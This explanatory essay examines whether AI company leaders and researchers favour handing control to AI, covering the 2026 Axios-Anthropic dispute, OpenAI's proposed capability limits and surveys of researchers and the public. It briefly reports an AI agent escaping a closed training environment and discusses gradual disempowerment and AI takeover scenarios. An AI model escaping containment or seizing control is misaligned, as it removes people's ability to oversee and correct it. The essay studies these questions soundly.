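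Consent and killing divide the writers more sharply. If conscious, happy and endlessly inventive AIs took over by force and killed everyone, they would still have both of Faggella's traits. Barnett's utilitarian would mourn the victims but might still think the future had turned out well. Shiller would have to condemn how the AIs came to power, even though they might live exactly the lives he hoped for. If everyone instead freely chose to have no children and left the world to kind machines that turned out to feel nothing, the result would be worthless to all three, even though nobody had been killed or forced.

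## Do people who run and staff AI companies want to hand control to AI?

People at AI companies decide what to build, and in November 2026 several of them argued publicly about whether humans should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. They were debating a handover in which humans would still be alive, and none of the executives involved defended replacing humanity.

### The Axios report

In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who described "a common view inside Anthropic", the company that makes the Claude models, that people should let superintelligent AI have some decision-making power. The article later narrows this claim to some employees. According to people who knew about internal discussions, these employees agree that humanity will give authority to superintelligent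 systems, and in many cases should do so instead of fighting to keep it.

The article describes a consensus among some employees but does not give their number, so the view may not be common. It also combines a forecast ("will") with a judgement ("should"), which makes it hard to tell how many of these employees want a handover and how many only expect one.

The phrase "some decision-making power" also covers even minor delegation. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the framing uncharitable at best, because anyone who lets Claude write code has already given it some decisions to make.

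One piece of evidence in the report was an Anthropic slide, made public through litigation, that described the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces it to a 2023 slide deck and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. The slide shows that somebody at Anthropic wrote the phrase, perhaps as a joke. The phrase is also an odd description of handing over control, because "in a box" implies that the AI is still confined.

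Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often publicly advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That training concerns how Claude should behave now, so an employee could fully support it and still hope that a later, more trustworthy model will be in charge.

### Governing society and completing a task

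Amodei replied on X the same day that he did not believe humans should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and compared rule by AI to autocracy. He argued that even if an autocrat could decide things more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Many members of the public gave a similar reason when pollsters asked them to assume that AI decides more accurately than people.

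His main complaint was that Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called AI governing society a terrible idea. He thought having AI complete whole tasks was clearly desirable in many cases, but said some deployments might have to slow down or stop.

The distinction accounts for some of the earlier remarks that Axios had quoted against him better than others.

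| Amodei's earlier remark | Governing or completing a task? |
|---|---|
| In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people will want to turn things over to AI (February 2026) | Depends on the case |
| Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if adversaries deploy them first (February 2026) | A task, if humans still decide whether to fight |
| AIs will lead research teams and give orders to humans (November 2024) | Authority over staff, but not over society |
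| In one possible future economy, AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans (2024 essay) | Close to governing |

The last remark is the most awkward for him, because much of what governments do is decide who gets what. But he offered it as one possibility and added that the AIs' judgements could derive from human values. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks on the topic.

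The distinction gets difficult in "life-critical" cases. Braking for a pedestrian is a task. Deciding which patients get a hospital's last ventilators is also a task with a beginning and an end, but an AI that does it is exercising power over people who may die as a result. By the test that Chin and colleagues proposed, humans keep control as long as they can still change the rules the AI follows or take it out of the hospital. That may be easy with one system and very hard with 10,000 systems that depend on each other, which is roughly how gradual disempowerment would happen. A person could therefore reject AI government, approve each task on its merits, and still end up with something close to AI government.

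Critics disagreed about whether to believe him. Mowshowitz thinks no AI company has a good alternative to handover, but he found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that Amodei supports handover. Those leaders' statements are evidence of their own views but only weak evidence of Amodei's.

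Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that Anthropic is trying to replace people with machines, and that nobody voted for this or would. This is a serious objection to the company's legitimacy, but it doesn't show that Amodei wants AI to rule.

Axios stood by its report. Its spokesperson told Newsweek that Mills was "one of the best in the business", that the story "speaks for itself" and that it had covered Anthropic's response at length. The spokesperson gave no new facts about how many employees hold the view or how strongly. Amodei's denial and the Axios report could both be true, because Amodei denied holding the view himself and Axios had mainly attributed it to some of his employees.

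### The rivals' statements

On 22 November, three days before the Axios report, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued in a post on X that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future, and that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over that future was "a terrible sales pitch". He objected more plainly at the DealBook Summit, where he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

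Neither Wang nor Altman named Anthropic, but Axios interpreted their remarks as criticism of the company. Mowshowitz thinks that what the report attributes to "top AI executives" is largely a talking point that often comes from OpenAI.

Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his complaint that they repeat slogans about human control without building their products any differently. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei about the slogans. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to Anthropic, because all these companies sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised.

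Wang rejects handing control to AI. However, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), a Chinese account based on TechCrunch's reporting, he also found it hard to imagine humans controlling unchecked recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs without human involvement.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future to get it. They added that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They gave the same reason for continuing to build AI and for limiting it: AI should empower people and leave them in control.

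They proposed two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

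As a shared measure they suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the *n* words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 scores 4, and one that gives every correct word 1/2 scores 2, so lower is better. One advantage is that different labs can calculate this single number on the same text. But language models already predict text better than people do, so the human score is not a useful limit. The score also doesn't measure whether a model could persuade a company's board to let it run the company.

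Limiting AI's abilities wouldn't rule out handing it control. A parliament could vote to let a moderately clever AI write all its laws, and people could in principle keep control of a brilliant one. A limit makes it easier for people to stay in charge, but they still have to want to.

Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post. That is a little harsh for a first proposal, but until somebody specifies these details, the two principles commit OpenAI to very little. Even the promise never to build superintelligence is conditional, and OpenAI would presumably help judge whether a particular system surrendered control.

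Altman reportedly told OpenAI staff at an internal meeting that he favoured an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, opposed letting one company get far enough ahead to stop all the others, and wanted humans to keep control. He also said that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors. This account comes from Huxiu, relaying a report by The Information that cited two people familiar with the meeting. The leaked remarks match his public position on control, but the pressure to compete could make that position hard to keep.

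### How much do these statements reveal?

A company's statement is weak evidence of private attitudes because an executive would probably make it either way. Most Americans reject AI rule, AI companies need customers and permits, and Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price on the day Amodei replied. Suppose that 95% of executives who oppose handover would publicly say so, and that 80% of those who secretly favour it would say the same. Someone who started out thinking it 50% likely that an executive opposed handover should then move to

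0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

The percentages are invented, but the shift stays small as long as the two groups would say nearly the same thing. Private attitudes may match the public statements exactly, but the statements are weak evidence that they do.

Actions that cost money are better evidence, though they bear more on whether companies fear losing control of AI than on whether they want to hand it over. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September because an AI agent had got out of a closed training environment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. These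 delays suggest that the companies take losing control of a model seriously. They don't rule out a wish to hand over control eventually, because someone who hoped to do that with a trustworthy AI would still be careful with models that aren't yet trustworthy.

Anonymous reports avoid the public-relations problem, since unnamed employees can say things that would embarrass their employer. But readers can't tell who is speaking, how many others agree, or what the speaker wants from the story. If 2% of a company's 5,000 employees favoured handover, that would be 100 people, enough to supply sources for many articles. Sources may also describe their colleagues' views unfairly, particularly if they have fallen out with them, and reporters can change "we'll probably have to" into "we should" when they paraphrase.

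Named employees who speak for themselves are a useful check on both. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has publicly disavowed the supposed consensus for handover. Boaz Barak of OpenAI has argued for keeping human control and warned that the current path leads to losing it. They too may adjust what they say, since they know their employers and the public are listening.

### Resignation and approval

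Teslo's *Handing over humanity* describes one unnamed AI developer who expected AI rule but did not prefer it. The essay's impression that this thinking is not unusual in San Francisco is based on only three weeks of living there. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but the estimate does not come from a survey.

The anecdote is more useful as an example of resignation. Teslo describes a developer who sounded as if somebody else had already settled the question. The developer was resigned because they believed nobody could stop superintelligence at this point. If a treaty made stopping possible, a resigned person should be relieved, while someone who approved of AI rule should be disappointed. Teslo has also said that some people building AI want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own, which suggests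 they are not looking forward to the result.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who does not work at an AI company, expresses conditional approval. Teslo quotes him as writing that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". That condition is demanding, but his preference would still hold if superintelligence turned out to be easy to prevent.

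Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks resignation explains most of the industry's apparent agreement that AI will sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him on this view: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." He adapted a lecture on the subject into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. He later told Axios that people don't always think handover is good, but that some do. Ball is describing what other people think, mostly people at organisations that compete with his employer or criticise it. Still, he mostly didn't make the easier accusation that his opponents *want* machines in charge.

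Engineers who dislike the idea of handing control to AI but think it inevitable may still help bring it about, by building the same systems as engineers who want it. The reluctant engineers would be much easier to stop, though, because they would welcome a workable alternative.

### Mothers, babies and mergers

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023, argued at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that trying to dominate superintelligent AIs wouldn't work because they would find ways around any restraint. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. For humans to survive, he said, developers should try to give AIs something like maternal instincts, so that the AIs care about people and don't want to stop caring. He admitted that he didn't know how to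 do this technically.

The comparison explains survival better than it explains control. A baby can get its mother out of bed at 3 a.m., but it doesn't choose where the family lives. The mother also expects it to grow up and take over its own life, while humanity might stay dependent forever. Hinton's future is therefore closer to a benevolent handover than to equal coexistence, and he offers it mainly because he thinks AI will otherwise replace us. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with him that week and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton repeated the idea in interviews later in 2025 and doesn't appear to have withdrawn it.

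Altman's earlier answer was that humans should merge with AI. In *The Merge*, a 2017 essay on his blog, he guessed that people would either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. He called merging "probably our best-case scenario", because he believed that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict. He counted anything from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot as a merge, and thought it had already begun.

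He seems to hold a weaker version of this view now. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay, he predicted that some people would probably decide to "plug in" while many others would go on living much as before. He treated merging there as a personal choice, no longer as humanity's best hope. He also co-founded Merge Labs, which works on connecting brains to computers and counts OpenAI among its investors. In his statements of November 2026, he relied on limits and safeguards to keep people in control.

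The two ideas are more compatible than they seem, because the proposed limits are set relative to human abilities and can rise "as human capabilities grow". If brain implants made people much more capable, the proposal would also allow much more capable AI, and the people still in control of the future might by then be partly machine.

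## How common is acceptance among AI researchers, and how does the public compare?

The most specific estimates of how many AI researchers would accept AI successors come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who is quoted in an AI Frontiers essay on utilitarianism. He thinks about 10% of people who work in AI could accept human extinction because they believe machines would be morally better than us and would improve the universe. He thinks about 5% are comfortable with it because they believe AI will be fitter to survive and almost every species eventually goes extinct.

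The essay gives no sample, questionnaire or method for these figures, so they are best treated as one well-connected person's impression of the field. It also doesn't specify whether the two groups overlap. The share of AI professionals who accept extinction for either reason could be anywhere from 10%, if the larger group includes everyone in the smaller one, to 15%, if the groups don't overlap. Some overlap is likely, since a person who expects machines to be better than us can easily believe they will be fitter too.

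An impression like this could be far off even if Critch remembered every conversation perfectly. He is known for his work on extinction risk, so people with strong views about extinction are probably more likely to discuss it with him. Suppose that 3% of AI professionals accept extinction, and that they are four times as likely as their colleagues to bring the subject up. Their share of the people who discuss it with him would be

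(0.03 × 4) / (0.03 × 4 + 0.97) ≈ 11%.

He could also have guessed too low, if people who would welcome extinction avoid saying so to someone who works to prevent it.

AI Frontiers treats the larger group as utilitarians and the smaller one as accelerationists, and gives the difference in size as a reason to fear utilitarians more. The estimates are too rough to support that conclusion. If Critch was thinking back over 200 people, he was comparing 20 with 10, and a few misremembered conversations would change the ratio a lot. The larger group also may not all be utilitarians, since a person might think AI would be morally superior because it would be fair and never lie, without wanting to maximise anyone's wellbeing.

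### Few believers, or many?

Jaron Lanier, a founding figure of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, says many AI researchers complain that people are too committed to their own species. He says they regard this loyalty as a "reprehensible mind virus" and think humans should get out of the way. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relays his remarks from a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, who calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics".

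Yet Lanier also thinks that there are few believers, and that they matter because they hold very influential positions. He could still run into them regularly if there were only a few hundred in a field of tens of thousands.

The claim about influence is harder to assess. Landymore's main example is Richard Sutton, who, as the article notes, doesn't run a big tech firm or design its models. The most powerful person among the article's examples, Larry Page, is a former chief executive whose remarks are reported secondhand.

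Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* gives a different impression, calling this kind of pro-extinction ideology "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". That could mean that many companies have some people who hold it, or that a large share of people at each company do. Lanier could agree with the first claim but not the second.

### Reasons to keep quiet

In 2025 Michael Druggan, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on X in favour of accelerationist ideas about AI and humanity. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, he announced shortly afterwards that he no longer worked there because of posts "relating to my stance on AI philosophy". The essay treats the case as a sign that AI companies may cut ties with employees who openly express such views.

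One departure is weak evidence about a whole industry, and xAI may be unusual. Musk says he founded OpenAI because Page didn't seem to care whether humanity survived, so he may be less tolerant than other employers of an employee who takes Page's side. But even without knowing how their own company would react, researchers elsewhere will probably keep quiet if they see even a small chance of losing their job and nothing to gain by posting.

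Fear of this kind could hide a lot of acceptance. If 10% of researchers accepted replacement and one in five of them told colleagues, colleagues would hear it from only 2% of researchers.

Journalism creates a bias in the other direction, making acceptance look more common, because a researcher who accepts human extinction makes a better story than one who opposes it. Articles also repeat the same few names. Landymore and AI Frontiers both use Sutton and Page as examples, and Truthdig uses Page too, so someone who reads all three could think they had learned of many more successionists than they had. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel out.

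### What surveys of researchers have asked

Surveys avoid some of these problems, but researchers have mostly answered questions about what will happen. The best-known survey is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In 2023 the group surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

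About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones but still saw at least a one-in-20 chance of something like extinction. Their answers don't show that they would choose to take that risk, let alone that they would be content if it went wrong.

The answer options also made it impossible to detect approval of AI successors. Grace and colleagues gave human extinction as their example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A researcher who hoped that AIs would replace humanity might have followed that example, or might have put replacement under "extremely good" and been counted as an optimist.

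According to AI Frontiers, researchers at Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life originating on Earth (including AIs), from "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. If happy AIs outlived us and spread across the galaxy, that would be a disaster in terms of hx-risk but hardly a loss in terms of x-risk. Surveyors could identify people who care only about x-risk by asking about both risks and how bad each would be.

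Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the AI Impacts survey for a different reason, its connection to effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to use resources to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Critics say this focus distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. If the survey does exaggerate, fewer researchers expect extinction than it suggests, but that wouldn't show how many would approve of AI successors.

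A newer edition would be useful because AI has changed a lot since 2023. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the project, replied to AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the 2024 results "should be out soon", but no newer results appear to have come out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the extinction question and still used the 1,321 researchers from 2023 as its human comparison.

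Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports a more recent estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He meant this as a warning, in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Outsiders may reasonably wonder why Hubinger still works at an AI company, but he could think the danger would be greater if people who worry about it left.

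### Worry and speed

Researchers bring up extinction much less when nobody prompts them. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential threats were mostly not what worried them most. Leaving extinction out of an answer doesn't show that someone is content with it, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance when asked and still name misinformation as their main worry. Similarly, many voters call extinction likely but leave AI out of their top two issues.

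In the same survey, four in ten of the 4,260 researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). Researchers were more likely to favour speed, and to see more benefits than risks, if they thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) was inevitable.

On average, belief that human-level AI is inevitable went with enthusiasm for it, which complicates the picture of the engineer who dislikes where AI is going but can't see how to stop it. Enthusiasts may find it easy to believe that AI will succeed, or people who think they can't stop it may learn to like it, as Jan Kulveit's account of successionism would suggest. Still, a person can think human-level AI is inevitable without thinking it will inevitably replace anyone.

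By late 2026 researchers seem to have become more cautious. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This could mean anything from a few months of extra testing to a permanent ban, so the result is weaker than it may sound.

As of July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down, and some may hope never to use it. Like the signatories of the superintelligence petition, they were self-selected.

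How fast a researcher wants to develop AI reveals little about how they feel about it replacing humanity. A follower of Daniel Faggella might want to go slowly because an AI that felt nothing would be an unworthy successor, and there might be no second chance to build a worthy one. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge forever might want to go fast because they hope AI will help treat their mother's cancer.

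Survey results also depend on which researchers answer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier labs that it would lead to explosive growth. Surveys of conference authors include many academics, so they may be a poor guide to the views of the people building the most powerful systems.

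### Experts and the public on identical questions

Pew Research Center asked both groups the same questions in 2024 and published the results in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. The public sample was representative, but the expert sample was not, because nobody has a complete list of AI experts to sample from.

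| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

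The gaps in the first five rows are large, but the gap in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. Experts who expect to benefit from AI are as keen as everyone else to have more say over how it affects them. Of the five questions in the table, this one is the most closely related to handover, but still not very closely related. A person can want to switch off an algorithm that screens their job application and have no opinion about who should govern.

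The two groups also look fairly similar in their views on the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The low end of that range is close to the "more than half" that Sandle reports for researchers. Each poll used its own wording, so the figures shouldn't be subtracted from one another, but nothing here resembles the 39-point gap in the first row of Pew's table.

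Some disagreements between AI researchers and the public are about who should be in charge of AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared the views of 524 machine learning specialists, surveyed in 2019, with those of the American public a year earlier. The specialists had a lot of trust in scientific and international organisations to manage AI, but little in national militaries. The public trusted the US military more than most other institutions. If these attitudes have lasted, the two groups could agree that humans should stay in control of AI but want very different people in charge.

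Academics' views may be closer to the public's than those of industry researchers are. Tech Brew reports that in the UCL survey, 25% of industry researchers thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, while academics agreed with the public. That difference is small and concerns a narrow topic. The difference was larger in the survey on AI with subjective experience, where researchers were less willing than the public to ban such systems. Both results provide little evidence about attitudes toward succession.

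Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want AI kept under human control. AI researchers don't seem to have answered that question, and their optimism about AI doesn't mean they would answer differently.

Acceptance among AI professionals and the public is hard to compare because the available figures concern different scenarios. Critch thinks that 10% to 15% of AI professionals accept human extinction, depending on the overlap, while 6.5% to 9.1% of the people in Coleman and colleagues' samples called extinction good. These figures would make AI professionals only slightly more accepting than the public. But Critch was guessing about people who want AIs to take over, and Coleman's participants mostly imagined a catastrophe with nothing after it. The similarity could easily disappear if both groups read the same scenario.

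### Why experts are more positive

Optimism about benefits probably explains much of the general enthusiasm for AI in Pew's results. Three quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally.

Optimism is a poor explanation for accepting succession. People usually hope for benefits such as cures and higher incomes, which humans have to be around to enjoy. In Schubert and colleagues' American sample, people who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse than other people did. If researchers follow the same pattern, their optimism should make them less willing to see humanity replaced. Optimism would favour succession only if it was about the AIs themselves, such as how wise or happy they would be, and Pew didn't ask about that.

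Moral theory could explain why a minority of researchers accept replacement, but it can't explain much of Pew's gap, because people can be excited about a chatbot without having a theory of value. AI Frontiers claims that a large fraction of people in AI development are utilitarians or lean heavily that way. Its evidence is largely friendships, marriages and former jobs that link people at Anthropic and other companies to EA. These links show that the people know each other, but not what any of them think about human extinction, and the essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse that outcome.

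In a survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause were far more likely than the public to find extinction uniquely bad. Many people in EA share that priority, so they may be among the least likely to accept human extinction. These results don't necessarily contradict AI Frontiers, because the survey described a catastrophe in which no AIs outlived humanity. A total utilitarian could be horrified by an empty universe but content with one full of happy AIs. To test the theory, researchers would have to ask the same people how they judge succession and whether they think it matters if humans or AIs have the wellbeing.

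The third explanation is that AI attracts people who were already enthusiastic. Part of this is measurable. In Pew's expert sample, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. For the average to come out at 56%, about three quarters of the experts must have been men. If half had been women, the average would have been

(63 + 36) / 2 = 49.5%.

The gap between experts and the public would then shrink from 39 points to about 32, so the shortage of women among experts accounts for roughly a sixth of it. Age and income might account for more, and so might the fact that people who dislike a technology rarely spend years learning to build it.

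Departures also affect the mix of views in the field. Coxon left because he thought the labs were endangering everyone, and Druggan apparently lost his job at xAI because of his opinions. If these cases are typical, companies lose people at both extremes, and the people who stay are more moderate than those who applied. But either kind of departure could easily be a hundred times more common than the other.

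Expertise is a weaker explanation for the difference between researchers and the public than it might seem. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can do were much more likely than those who scored lowest to call extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI. Expertise could still have an effect, since doing well on a quiz is very different from having a career in machine learning, but the result makes it hard to claim that the public would accept AI replacing humanity if it understood the technology.

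### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have put the same succession scenario to representative samples of AI researchers and the public. Pollsters would have to describe how humanity ends and what the AIs are like, and ask whether the outcome would be acceptable, separately from how likely it is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. Its organisers could add a question about succession.

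The samples needn't be enormous. Suppose that 10% of researchers and 5% of the public would accept the scenario. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about

2.8² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² ≈ 430 people.

Recruiting 430 researchers would take about 7,000 invitations if the participation rate were the same as in the survey on subjective experience, where 6.2% of those invited took part. People with strong feelings about succession might also be the most likely to reply, which would repeat the problem with Critch's conversations on a larger scale. To limit this, the invitation could describe a general survey about AI without mentioning succession.

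Researchers who fear for their jobs might lie even in an anonymous survey. Pollsters have a method for this called a list experiment. Half the researchers would see four harmless statements, and the other half would see the same four plus a statement that it would be acceptable for AI successors to replace humanity. Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.2, about 10% of researchers would agree with the extra statement, though nobody could tell which ones.

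The drawback is that people vary in how many of the harmless statements they agree with, which adds noise. If the totals had a standard deviation of 1, a survey would need about 1,570 researchers in each half, or 3,140 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10%. The AI Impacts survey had fewer respondents than that, and UCL's had more.
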